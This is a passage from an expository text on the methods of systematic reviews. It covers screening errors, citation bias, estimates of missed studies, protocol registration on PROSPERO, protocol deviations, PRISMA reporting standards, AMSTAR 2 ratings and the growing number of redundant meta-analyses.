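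Reviewers who screen alone vary a great deal in how many relevant studies they miss. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen et al., 2019) compared 23 screenings by individual reviewers with the studies that a full screening had identified. The median share of relevant studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. The median was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones. These figures come from only nine people, three of them less experienced. One of those three missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies in one review. In all three reviews this person screened, leaving out the missed studies would have changed the findings substantially. In the four re-analysed screenings by experienced reviewers, the missed studies made little or no difference.

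According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane accepts a single screener for titles and abstracts if a team cannot manage two, but it calls for two people to judge the full texts. Screening can lose relevant studies in addition to those the search missed. If a search retrieves 90% of the relevant studies and one screener keeps 87% of those, the review ends up with 78% of all relevant studies. With two screeners who keep 97%, it ends up with 87%.

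Specialists in selective citation can miss studies too. In their 2017 review of citation bias, Duyx and colleagues overlooked Gøtzsche's 1987 article. They described the review as the first on the subject and claimed that it covered all the available evidence. Gøtzsche found the search term "referenc\* bias\*" in the review's protocol. When he entered it in PubMed in August 2021, it retrieved his 1987 article and a 2005 paper from his research group that the review had also left out. Both have "reference bias" in their titles. The reviewers also said they had checked the reference lists of the studies they included, and three of those studies cite the 1987 article.

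It is unclear why the review missed the article. The search may have worked differently when the reviewers ran it, or it may have found the article and a screener rejected it. Citation bias is an unlikely explanation, because both missing papers support the review's conclusion. The 2005 paper examined 38 narrative reviews that recommended physical measures against house dust mites for people with asthma. The references favoured positive trials in 27 of these reviews and negative trials in only one. Duyx and colleagues responded to Gøtzsche with a letter in 2022.

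### How bias gets back in

If a search misses studies at random, the review's estimate becomes less precise but does not shift in a particular direction. Omissions that depend on a study's results are more harmful, and relying on reference lists or abstracts can cause them.

*Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews* (Vassar, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) examined 539 reviews in ear, nose and throat medicine. Reviewers had searched reference lists for 72% of them, and in more than half of those reviews this was the only search outside the databases. Researchers cite positive studies more often, so these studies are easier to find in reference lists.

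Checking reference lists can make a search more complete but leave the evidence less balanced, because positive trials are more likely to be cited. Suppose there are ten trials, five positive and five negative, and the database search misses one of each. If the reviewer then finds the missing positive trial in a reference list but not the negative one, recall rises from 80% to 90%, and the review goes from four trials of each kind to five positive and four negative.

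Vassar and colleagues encourage reviewers to move away from searching reference lists, but doing so would miss relevant studies. In a review of complex interventions that they cite, reference lists supplied 41% of the included articles, while two weeks of database searching supplied 35%. In the diabetes reviews that Justesen and colleagues examined, reference lists added a median of 2.5 studies per review. Vassar and colleagues also recommend that reviewers state which studies came from reference lists and repeat the meta-analysis without them, which would let reviewers keep the additional studies. None of the 539 reviews identified which studies came from reference lists, so these reviews can't show how much bias the practice adds.

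Abstracts can omit negative results that the full text reports in full. A study of diesel exhaust may cover a dozen cancers, mention only the one positive result in its abstract, and report bladder cancer only in a table. To see how often this happens, Duyx and colleagues ran their diesel search without the bladder terms, so that it covered cancer in general, and then read the full texts. They found 28 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, with results on bladder cancer. The search with the bladder terms found only 12 of them, the only ones that mentioned the bladder in the title, abstract or keywords.

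The 12 studies gave a pooled risk ratio of 1.10, meaning a 10% higher risk of bladder cancer among people exposed to diesel exhaust, while all 28 studies gave 1.03. Subject headings did not help, because when an article covers more than three outcomes, MEDLINE's indexers may give it one general heading, such as the one for cancer, instead of a heading for each outcome.

The shift from 1.10 to 1.03 is small compared with the uncertainty. The confidence intervals are 0.97 to 1.25 and 0.96 to 1.11, so both results are compatible with no effect. The 16 hidden studies contained 19% of the evidence, measured by the number of bladder cancers expected if diesel had no effect. The team also picked this topic because many of the studies were likely to cover several diseases. The bias is probably weaker in clinical trials, which often have a single main outcome that usually appears in the abstract.

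Trials can be hard to find if they have no abstract. In the 60 Cochrane reviews that Ewald and colleagues examined, the searches missed 265 references that were in the three main databases. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches retrieved.

### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, applied this method to searches for studies. The formula is:

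estimated total = (studies found by search A × studies found by search B) ÷ studies found by both

Suppose search A finds 60 relevant studies and search B finds 50, with 40 in common. Search B finds 40 of A's 60 studies, or two-thirds. If B's 50 studies are also two-thirds of all relevant studies, there are 75 in total. The two searches find 70 different studies (60 + 50 − 40), so their combined recall is 70 out of 75, or 93%.

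*Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* applies the method to a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care. The reviewers had found 40 articles and, by the model's estimate, missed three (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* proposes using such estimates to decide when to stop searching.

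The simple formula assumes that a study found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But some studies are easier to find in any search. Suppose there are really 100 relevant studies, 60 prominent and 40 obscure. Search A finds 52 of the prominent studies and 8 of the obscure ones, and search B finds 45 and 5. If the searches are independent within each group, they will have about 39 prominent studies and one obscure study in common. The searches again find 60 and 50 studies, with 40 in common, so the formula still estimates recall at 93%, although true recall is 70%.

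Real searches probably share this weakness. Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* that large studies tend to appear in prestigious journals and attract more citations, so even a simple search is likely to find them. Databases also share records. Embase's website, for example, also searches MEDLINE, which creates overlap unrelated to how thorough either search is. If two searches cover different material, such as English and Chinese journals, the overlap is too small and the formula overestimates how much is missing. But reviewers usually compare searches of similar databases, so an estimate of 93% is probably too high.

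### When more searching changes the conclusion

A review that misses some studies can still reach the right answer. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses using only the studies in PubMed. The pooled odds ratio changed by less than 5% in 81% of them. In about 10%, it changed by at least 20% or no usable data remained. The team found no sign that using fewer studies systematically made treatments look better or worse. But they assumed that a reviewer would find everything in PubMed, which Bramer's figures show is optimistic.

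Ewald and colleagues repeated the searches for 47 Cochrane meta-analyses, using 14 combinations of the three main databases and reference lists. Depending on the combination, the estimate was identical to the original in 34% to 79% of the meta-analyses. In 6% to 13%, the estimate pointed to the opposite effect or the team could no longer calculate it. The changes went in no consistent direction.

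A changed estimate does not always change a reviewer's conclusion. In the same project, Ewald and colleagues (2022) therefore showed the recalculated results for 60 reviews to the original authors. For 56 reviews, the authors would have kept their conclusion with only MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL, though sometimes with less certainty. One conclusion would have reversed, and in three reviews the authors could no longer draw one. Authors may be reluctant to abandon a published conclusion, so these figures could understate the effect of a restricted search.

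Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how people will use the review. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which 556 guideline developers and policy makers said how often they would tolerate a wrong answer in exchange for a faster review. The median was 10%, about the same as the share of meta-analyses whose results changed by 20% or more when the team used only PubMed.

Extra searching is more valuable when there are few studies. In a meta-analysis of equally precise trials, losing one of four makes the standard error 15% larger, while losing one of 20 makes it only 3% larger. The median meta-analysis in Marshall's sample had four trials.

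How much a search finds also depends on the subject. In Ewald's 60 reviews, searches of the three databases found 92% of the references on drug treatments but only 74% of those on other treatments. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes nine rapid reviews, three on each of three topics that Cochrane had already reviewed. All six on cancer reached the same conclusions as Cochrane, although the authors would have been less certain on one of the two cancer topics. On the third topic, in public health, two of the three reviews found too little evidence to reach any conclusion.

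The case for searching grey literature is less clear. Marshall and colleagues cite a study of child health reviews in which leaving out unpublished and non-English studies rarely changed the results. But only unpublished work that the reviewers had found could be left out. All these comparisons use the full search as the standard, so they cannot detect a bias that the full and restricted searches share, such as when both miss the same negative trials.

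## Does fixing the rules in advance stop reviewers from choosing convenient studies?

A reviewer who finds every study can still choose among them by writing inclusion criteria that exclude those with unwelcome results. Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a migraine drug, all the same size. In four of them the drug prevented two headache days a month, and in the other six it made no difference, so the average benefit is 0.8 days a month. A reviewer who knows these results decides to include only trials that lasted at least eight weeks, on the grounds that the drug needs time to work. Three of the favourable trials lasted that long, but only one of the others did. The drug now shows a benefit in three of four trials instead of four of ten, and the average benefit has almost doubled to 1.5 days.

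A sceptic could argue just as plausibly for including only the shorter trials, because too many patients drop out of long ones. That leaves one favourable trial and five unfavourable ones, with an average benefit of 0.33 days. Neither reviewer has missed a study or made an arithmetic error, and both can state their rule openly in the finished paper. As in the vitamin C dispute, readers would need a dated protocol to tell whether each reviewer chose the rule before seeing the results.

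### What a protocol fixes

Reviewers usually frame their question with four elements known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In an example from Senarathne's *Guide to PROSPERO Registration* (2025), the population is children of any age taking antibiotics, the intervention is any probiotic, the comparison is a placebo or no probiotic, and the outcome is diarrhoea associated with the antibiotics. Many teams add the study design, which makes PICOS. Each element rules out some later choices. A reviewer who has written "any probiotic" would have to depart from the plan to drop the trials of one bacterial strain because they failed.

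Reviewers also need to rank their outcomes in advance. If a treatment does nothing and a review tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant. Reviewers who rank their outcomes afterwards can present that one as the main result. According to Kirkham, Altman and Williamson's *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process* (2010), the *Cochrane Handbook* advised reviewers to name no more than three primary outcomes, normally including at least one benefit and one harm.

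The rest of the protocol covers the search, the screening, the assessment of risk of bias and the planned analyses. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of the causes of disease, also asks reviewers to list the likely confounders in advance. The *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015 statement* provides a checklist for protocols, as PRISMA does for finished reviews. PRISMA-P calls for clear reporting partly so that readers can spot outcomes that changed during the review. An update has been in development since 2024, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews*.

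### PROSPERO

A protocol is no help to readers unless it is public. In 2011 the University of York in England opened PROSPERO, a free public register of systematic reviews with health-related outcomes. Its founders argued in *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense* that reviewers are likely to face the same pressures to be selective as the researchers whose studies they assess. At the time, reviewers reported having worked from a protocol in only about half of all reviews.

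Authors fill in a PROSPERO form with the PICO elements, study designs, databases, screening method, outcomes, planned synthesis, funding, conflicts of interest and how far the review has progressed. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* reports that staff originally checked that each submission was clear and within the register's scope. According to Booth, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), they did not peer-review submissions or judge their rigour. Either of the migraine rules would therefore have passed these checks.

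PROSPERO soon received too many submissions to check by hand. It published 359 records in its first year and about 215 a day in November 2024, according to the University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025). The university relaunched the site in March 2025. The site now publishes submissions automatically once all the authors have approved them, and makes it easier to find similar registered reviews, according to the University of York's *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!* (2025).

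Authors can amend a registration record, but the earlier versions stay public. By 2026 the versions were numbered, and readers could open each one. The record for *Clinical efficacy and safety of medicines procured through China's national volume-based procurement policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 seven months after registration. The paper also disclosed that the review was registered through PROSPERO's training route. Training records do not appear in the register's search results, so readers need the direct link to find them.

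A registration number proves little unless someone checks it. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions in North African Countries* (2026) audited 38 reviews, of which 19 were described as registered. Only three of the 19 had updated registration records. Two gave an incorrect number, and the auditors could find no registration for one of these. Another used the registration details of a different team's review.

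### How often reviewers depart from the plan

In 2002 Silagy, Middleton and Hopewell compared 47 new Cochrane reviews with their published protocols and found major changes to at least one section, most often the methods, in 43. Kirkham and colleagues compared only the outcomes in 288 Cochrane reviews from 2006–07 with those in the protocols, and found a discrepancy in 64 (22%). Four of the 64 reviews included an explanation for the discrepancy.

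Other reviewers do not follow their plans any more closely. Tricco, Cogo and colleagues (2016), in *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome*, checked 96 non-Cochrane reviews against their PROSPERO records. The primary outcome had changed in 31, and only one review gave a reason. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistencies in study eligibility criteria are common between non‐Cochrane systematic reviews*, compared 100 reviews with their records and found different eligibility criteria in 90. Only one review explained a change. A more recent study, *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026), found fewer discrepancies. Of 129 registered reviews of treatment with light, 29 departed from their protocols, six of them in major ways.

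These rates range from 22% to over 90% partly because the researchers counted different things. A reworded definition and a new patient group can both count as a change. *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication* (Siebert et al., 2023) therefore graded changes by size in 97 Cochrane reviews and 97 other registered reviews from 2018. Major changes included adding a primary outcome or switching to a different population. At least one major change occurred in 29% of the Cochrane reviews and 40% of the others.

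Cochrane authors failed to report 43% of their changes to PICOS elements, while non-Cochrane authors failed to report 96%. Since 2008, Cochrane has required authors to report changes, and since 2013 its editorial unit has arranged checks that new reviews do so. Enforcement probably explains much of the gap, though Cochrane authors may also be more careful. There is less evidence that enforcement makes reviewers keep to their plans, since 55% of the Cochrane reviews and 67% of the others had changed a PICOS element, a difference that could be due to chance.

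Some departures are omissions. *Over a third of systematic reviews did not fully report the adverse events outcome* examined registered reviews that had planned to cover harms. Omitting harms makes a treatment look better even if every figure on its benefits is correct.

Loose wording in a protocol can also make a departure count as compliance. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination against infant lower respiratory tract infections* (2026) had a registered plan for at least two people, or a "person–machine combination", to screen the studies independently. When the second reviewer fell ill, one person screened them with a large language model as an additional check. The paper discloses this and concludes that the protocol needed no amendment.

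### Do the changes follow the results?

A change to the plan is much less worrying if it has nothing to do with the results. Kirkham and colleagues asked lead authors why a primary outcome had changed in 48 Cochrane reviews, and 28 could give a reason. Seven had followed the advice of editors or peer reviewers. Another seven had reconsidered an outcome's importance before they read the trial results. Eight had made the change after reading the results, and none acknowledged it in the review. The figures depend on what authors remembered and were willing to admit, so eight is probably a minimum.

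The team also checked whether the changes favoured significant results. Where reviewers had added a primary outcome or promoted an existing outcome to primary, 14 of 26 meta-analyses significantly favoured the treatment, compared with 67 of 206 where the outcome had not changed. The first share is 1.66 times the second (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). Demoted outcomes were about as likely to be significant as unchanged ones. Bias could explain the first result, but reviewers may also promote an outcome because many trials report it, and having more data makes a significant result more likely.

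Later studies have not settled the question. Tricco and colleagues found that authors were about twice as likely to add or promote an outcome when the pooled result was favourable and significant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 8.63, which is compatible with no bias or a very large one. They also cite a 2014 Cochrane review that combined two earlier studies and found no significant association. According to the NHS's summary of *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews*, 150 of a larger sample of 350 Cochrane reviews had outcome discrepancies, and 35 of those, a tenth of the whole sample, were at high risk of bias. Some reviewers clearly change outcomes after seeing the results, but nobody has a good estimate of how much this shifts the conclusions of reviews in general.

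### Are registered reviews better?

*Protocol registration or development may benefit the design, conduct and reporting of dose-response meta-analysis* compared 45 meta-analyses that had a protocol or registration with 90 similar ones that did not. The first group averaged 9.47 points and the second 8.58 on a version of AMSTAR, a checklist for the quality of reviews. Authors in the first group were much more likely to document their search strategy and somewhat more likely to have two people extract the data. The two groups were about equally likely to have two people select the studies and to search at least two databases.

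Such comparisons can't show that registration improves reviews, because careful teams are more likely both to register and to do the other things on the checklist. Diligence is a confounder, and researchers can match reviews only on characteristics they can measure. Tricco and colleagues estimated that authors registered only 18% of systematic reviews in 2013, including those registered with Cochrane, so the ones who did were probably not typical. More selective journals may also demand both registration and better methods. In *Association Between Prospective Registration and Quality of Systematic Reviews in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, 36% of the registered reviews appeared in journals with an impact factor of at least 5, compared with 24% of the unregistered ones.

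A registered review may also earn a point on the original AMSTAR checklist just for being registered, because the first item is whether the reviewers designed the review in advance. That point can account for part of any difference in scores between registered and unregistered reviews.

Registration doesn't guarantee quality. Siebert's team rated 70 of the 97 registered non-Cochrane reviews it assessed as low or critically low in quality. A fair test of registration's effect would randomly assign review teams to register or not.

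### The studies already exist

Researchers who register a clinical trial before enrolling any patients cannot know its results, but reviewers usually write their protocol after most of the studies they will include have come out. Reviewers who specialize in the subject will have read many of those studies and may have run some themselves. For example, Harri Hemilä, who co-wrote the 2013 Cochrane review of the vitamin C trials, had been publishing analyses of them since at least 1996. He could not have come to the review's protocol unaware of the results, though that does not make the review biased.

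A protocol guards against later changes to the rules, but it does not stop reviewers from writing convenient rules to begin with. The reviewer who wanted only long migraine trials could register that rule, follow it exactly and disclose everything. The finished review would match the protocol, so the studies of deviations described above cannot detect this kind of selection.

PROSPERO's founders recommended registering before screening begins, but their original rule let authors register at any point until they had finished extracting the data, so they could have extracted nearly all the results before registering. Late registration still happens. *Assessing organisational and technological readiness for artificial intelligence implementation in the Ghana health service* (2026) reports searches between June and August 2025 and registration in March 2026, when screening was finished and data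 extraction was under way. It acknowledges the late registration as a limitation and says that the search strategy was largely developed before it was used.

Authors can also revise the record to match the paper. *Robot‐Assisted Upper‐Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* (2026) reports that its authors did this while finalising the manuscript. It warns readers not to treat the record as fully prospective in the strictest sense, but says that the core criteria and main planned analyses had not changed. To check such a statement, a reader has to read the earlier versions of the record, because the latest one will agree with the paper.

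Outside scrutiny offers some protection. Kirkham and colleagues recommend that Cochrane groups have an external panel review each protocol before the work starts, and a panel member who knows the migraine trials might ask why eight weeks was the limit. After publication, readers can test a rule if the authors list the studies they excluded. A reader who added the six short trials back would see the benefit fall from 1.5 days to 0.8. But 63 of the 96 registered reviews that Tricco and colleagues examined had no such list.

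### When a change is justified

Forbidding all changes to the protocol would make some reviews worse. The Cochrane reviews in Siebert's sample took an average of 41 months from protocol to publication, and in that time a better way to measure an outcome may appear or an expert may point out a mistake. *COSMOS-E* advises that reviewers may adapt a protocol to the number and type of studies available, but not to the studies' results, and should report what they changed.

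Even justified changes to the rules can cause trouble if the paper doesn't mention them. After a journal accepted a review of face masks and respiratory infections in 2022, the authors amended its PROSPERO record. Peer reviewers had asked them to revise the question, extend the search and use a newer tool for assessing risk of bias. The paper did not discuss the amendments, and other people raised concerns. *Correction: Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections* reports that an external reviewer found the changes justified but concluded that the paper should have acknowledged them.

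The availability of studies can be hard to separate from their results. *Use of C-reactive protein to guide the antibiotic therapy in hospitalized patients* was originally meant to include only patients in intensive care. The reviewers found few such studies, so they added patients from ordinary wards and emergency rooms, and said so. A shortage of studies is a good reason to widen the criteria. They also dropped length of hospital stay from their primary outcomes because some of the studies had no data on it. That is riskier, and Kirkham and colleagues advise against redefining outcomes to suit what the studies report. Researchers sometimes leave an outcome out of a paper because the treatment made no difference to it, and a reviewer who then drops that outcome repeats their selection.

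## What did reporting standards such as PRISMA change?

A reader can compare a review with its protocol only if the finished paper says what the reviewers did. Early meta-analyses often left this out. In a survey of 86 meta-analyses published between 1950 and 1986, only 28% dealt with all six areas that the surveyors considered critical, and a 1996 update found little change, according to *Does updating improve the methodological and reporting quality of systematic reviews?*

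In 1999 a group of 30 researchers, clinicians, statisticians and journal editors published QUOROM, a checklist of 18 items that authors should report in a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Ten years later its successor, PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), extended the list to 27 items and covered systematic reviews as well.

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version. Cynthia Mulrow, whose 1987 audit embarrassed the medical journals, is a co-author. The checklist still has 27 numbered items, but some have several parts, making 42 in all. Review authors should now report the full search for every database, whereas the 2009 version required this for only one. They should also say how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently, name the studies that nearly qualified and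 explain their exclusion, and describe any change to the registered plan.

PRISMA has extensions for particular kinds of review and for parts of a review. PRISMA-S, published in 2021, has 16 items on the literature search. There is no official extension yet for using AI to conduct reviews, although under PRISMA 2020 authors should already report details of any automation. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed a checklist called PRISMA-trAIce, under which authors would count records rejected by AI separately from those rejected by people. The group that oversees PRISMA declined to endorse it because its developers had adapted existing guidelines without a formal consensus process. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA-trAIce*, say that official guidance is coming. The similarly named PRISMA-AI, which the PRISMA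 website lists as under development, is for reviews of AI treatments and tests.

### How a flow diagram accounts for every record

The best-known part of PRISMA is a diagram that follows the search results from the first count to the final list of studies. Suppose a review reports these numbers:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Records found in databases and registers | | 2,500 |
| Duplicates | 700 | 1,800 |
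| Rejected on title and abstract | 1,650 | 150 |
| Full text unobtainable | 6 | 144 |
| Rejected on full text | 120 | 24 |

The four removals total 2,476, which with the 24 remaining records accounts for all 2,500. If the reviewers had reported looking for 140 full texts, a reader would know that ten records had disappeared without explanation. Reviewers also break down the 120 full-text rejections by reason, for example 52 with the wrong patients, 41 with no comparison group and 27 with no relevant outcome.

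The 24 remaining reports may cover fewer than 24 studies, because one study can produce several reports. If four trials each appear in two of the reports, the review contains 20 studies. A reviewer who treated the reports as 24 separate studies would count those four trials twice in the meta-analysis.

The diagram only counts records, though, so readers can't tell which 1,650 the screeners rejected on title and abstract, or whether they were right to. Readers would need the screening file for that, and few authors share it. The full-text rejections are easier to check if the authors name them. The reviewer who excluded six short migraine trials would have to enter them in the diagram as "treatment under eight weeks: 6" and cite any that otherwise seemed to qualify, but the biased rule would still comply with PRISMA.

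### A complete report of a poor review

Reporting a method is different from carrying it out well, and neither guarantees a correct result. An author who writes "one of us searched PubMed for a single word and screened the results alone" has honestly reported a bad search. Another team may search thoroughly but forget to report its search terms. Either review could reach the right answer, although the second is more likely to.

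PRISMA covers only how reviews are reported. Page and colleagues say that it is not meant to guide the conduct of reviews and should not be used to rate their quality. An author who relies on it to plan a search will learn that the databases should be named, but not which ones to choose. Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews*, examined a random sample of 200 reviews that cited PRISMA 2020. Only 20.5% clearly described using it for reporting, while 55.5% described using it for something else, typically as a guide to conducting the review. Some authors in the latter group may just have worded this carelessly, since the study looked at what they wrote about PRISMA and not at how they worked.

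Even with a good method, reviewers can draw the wrong conclusion from their results. Olsen, Middleton and colleagues (2001), in *Quality of Cochrane reviews*, recruited ten methodologists, all with ties to Cochrane, to read the 53 reviews first published in one 1998 issue of the Cochrane Library. They assessed 52 and found major problems in 15. In nine reviews, the evidence did not fully support the conclusion, and all nine conclusions were too favourable to the new treatment. If such mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine favouring the new treatment would be 1 in 512.

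The assessors worked without a checklist, and when two of them read the same review, they gave it the same grade in a third of cases. But they had to agree on a joint assessment before most of the major criticisms went to the reviewers. Cochrane responded with better advice on writing conclusions. A reporting checklist could not have caught the overoptimistic conclusions, because they satisfy the item for a conclusion as well as fair ones do.

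### Why AMSTAR 2 fails most reviews

To judge how reviewers did their work, many people use AMSTAR 2, a set of 16 questions that Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, published for reviews of health care treatments. Seven of the questions are critical. They ask whether the reviewers:

- registered a protocol before starting
- searched adequately
- listed the studies they excluded and justified the exclusions
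- assessed each study's risk of bias properly
- used suitable methods for any meta-analysis
- took risk of bias into account when interpreting the results
- investigated publication bias.

A review with one critical flaw is rated "low", and a review with two or more is rated "critically low", which means it "should not be relied on" for an accurate and comprehensive summary.

This rule is severe even on fairly careful reviewers. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of satisfying each of the seven critical questions, independently of the others. It will satisfy all seven in 21% of its reviews and miss exactly one in 37%. The other 42% will be rated critically low. If the chance for each question falls to 70%, that share rises to 67%.

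In practice, two of the seven questions account for many of the poor ratings. *Does physical exercise improve the capacity for independent living* applied AMSTAR 2 to 30 reviews of exercise for people with dementia or milder cognitive problems, and rated one high, eight low and 21 critically low. All 30 had searched comprehensively, and all but one had assessed risk of bias satisfactorily. But only 12 had a registered protocol, and only three listed the studies they had excluded. Sixteen had neither a registered protocol nor a list of excluded studies, which was enough to rate them critically low.

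AMSTAR 2 is partly a test of reporting, because assessors must answer "no" when a paper lacks the information. A team that excluded studies for good reasons but didn't publish the list gets the same answer as a team that excluded them arbitrarily. That is defensible, because readers can't tell the two apart. But a "critically low" rating often means that a review's methods can't be verified, so it is weak evidence that the review's conclusion is wrong. Shea and colleagues allow for this by letting information from the reviewers overturn a rating and letting assessors choose different critical questions for different topics.

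### The audit of the US dietary guidelines

The American government updates its dietary guidelines at least every five years, drawing partly on systematic reviews by a specialist federal team. In *Reliability and reproducibility of systematic reviews informing the 2020–2025 Dietary Guidelines*, Bodnaruc, Khan and colleagues (2024) audited eight of these reviews, all on dietary patterns. The eight satisfied 74% of the PRISMA 2020 items and 63% of the PRISMA-S items, and all were rated critically low on AMSTAR 2.

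The auditors then tried to repeat part of one review, on diet and cognitive decline. The original team had reported 5,621 records before removing duplicates, but the auditors got 10,201 when they ran the published search in the same three databases. They could not match the original end date exactly, and the databases may have changed, but they thought these differences were unlikely to explain the whole gap. The search also contained errors, such as phrases without quotation marks. PRISMA-S recommends reporting how many records came from each database. The original team had not done this, so the auditors could not find out which search had gone wrong.

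A large part of the poor rating came from the federal team's decision, made before it saw the studies, to summarise them in words without a meta-analysis. The team did not justify this decision. But after examining the studies on cognitive decline, the auditors concluded that a meta-analysis would probably have been inappropriate for most outcomes because the studies were too few and too different. They still pooled two groups of three studies, and in both a healthier diet was associated with less cognitive decline, consistent with the original review.

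So one review's conclusion held up even though the review was incompletely reported, had a faulty search and received the lowest possible rating. But the auditors pooled studies that the review had already found, so their check could not show whether the faulty search had missed others that disagreed. They also tested only one conclusion from the eight reviews. Two of the auditors, Beverley Shea and David Moher, had helped create the tools they were applying, though the result gives little support to AMSTAR 2 as a guide to which conclusions are wrong.

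### Did reporting improve?

The evidence that PRISMA changed what authors report is much weaker than the evidence that reviewers cite it. By August 2020, the 2009 version had received more than 60,000 citations, and almost 200 journals and organisations had endorsed it.

In *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, Page and Moher (2017) pooled 57 studies that had checked a total of 6,487 reviews against the PRISMA checklist. On 11 of the 27 items, fewer than two-thirds of the reviews complied, and on six, including the items on the protocol and on funding, fewer than half did. Among the 2,382 reviews known to date from 2010 or later, compliance was higher on nearly every item but still below two-thirds on nine.

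That improvement may have had other causes. PROSPERO opened in 2011, for example, and reviewers were gaining experience. Page and Moher found only six studies that compared reporting before and after some change, and none had a control group. Suppose a journal starts to require the PRISMA checklist and its authors' compliance rises from 60% to 70%. If compliance at similar journals without the requirement rose from 58% to 67% over the same years, the requirement may have added only one percentage point, not the ten that a study without those journals would suggest.

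Eight studies compared reviews according to whether the journal endorsed PRISMA. They share a weakness with comparisons of registered and unregistered reviews, since journals that endorse a standard may also have stricter editors and attract more careful authors. A journal may also endorse PRISMA merely by suggesting it in the instructions to authors. Page and colleagues acknowledge that observational studies link PRISMA to fuller reporting but don't establish whether PRISMA caused it. Of 31 proposed ways to make authors follow reporting guidelines, researchers had evaluated only 11, mostly in studies at high risk of confounding.

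A comparison in emergency medicine journals is less encouraging. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* compared 31 reviews that used PRISMA 2020 with 100 that did not. The groups differed significantly on only one of 41 items, the assessment of bias from missing results. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 41 comparisons at the 5% level. But with only 31 reviews in one group, the study could easily have missed modest improvements.

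Estimates of compliance with PRISMA 2020 vary widely. Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist*, examined 67 non-Cochrane reviews from 2022 and early 2023 whose authors said they had used it. On average the reviews met 43% of the items, and none met them all. Only eight reported their searches fully enough to meet the relevant item, and only seven properly reported the studies they had excluded. By contrast, *Reporting Quality of Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, on injury prevention in football, found average compliance of 70%.

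Much of the gap probably comes from how strictly the items were marked. Ivaldi and colleagues passed an item only if the authors reported every essential element. If an item has three essential elements and authors report each one independently 75% of the time, only 42% of reviews will pass, although a lenient marker might put compliance at 75%. Under either standard, readers will often be unable to rerun a search. Even a fully reported search may not give the same results, as the dietary auditors found.

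### Too many reviews

While methodologists were trying to improve systematic reviews, the number of reviews was growing rapidly. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, argued in *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016) that most were of little use. Between 1991 and 2014, the yearly number of systematic reviews in PubMed grew about 28-fold, while the number of all papers grew about 2.5-fold. Researchers published 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression between 2007 and 2014, and many of these researchers worked for drug companies or had ties to them. Ioannidis estimated that only about 3% of all meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful.

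An author with 185 meta-analyses to choose from can cite selectively by picking a convenient one, just as an author with many trials can pick a convenient trial, even if all 185 meta-analyses satisfy PRISMA.

The 3% figure is Ioannidis's rough judgement, and other researchers could use different criteria. Repetition can also be useful, since it took a second team to discover that the dietary search could not be reproduced. Tugwell and colleagues proposed a checklist in *When to replicate systematic reviews of interventions* (2020) to help separate useful replication from wasteful duplication. The 185 meta-analyses may also have covered different drugs, patients and side effects, in which case they overlap less than they appear to.

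The output of systematic reviews has kept growing. In 2010 Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers estimated it at 11 a day. Hoffmann and colleagues, using a different method, counted nearly 80 a day in 2019. PROSPERO added 215 new records a day in late 2024, so the number is probably higher now, though some registered reviews are never published.

Some of the growth in systematic reviews may reflect wider use of the label. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews* (Faggion, Bakas and Wasiak, 2017) examined 275 reviews on managing disease from five leading medical journals in 2015–16. It counted a review as systematic if its authors called it one, and 75 qualified. Sixty of these described how the authors had searched, selected studies, extracted data and assessed quality, while two described no method. The other 200 reviews, including all 30 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*,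 were narrative, although 126 of the 200 gave some account of the search.

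## How do reviewers decide which evidence to trust, and do they agree?

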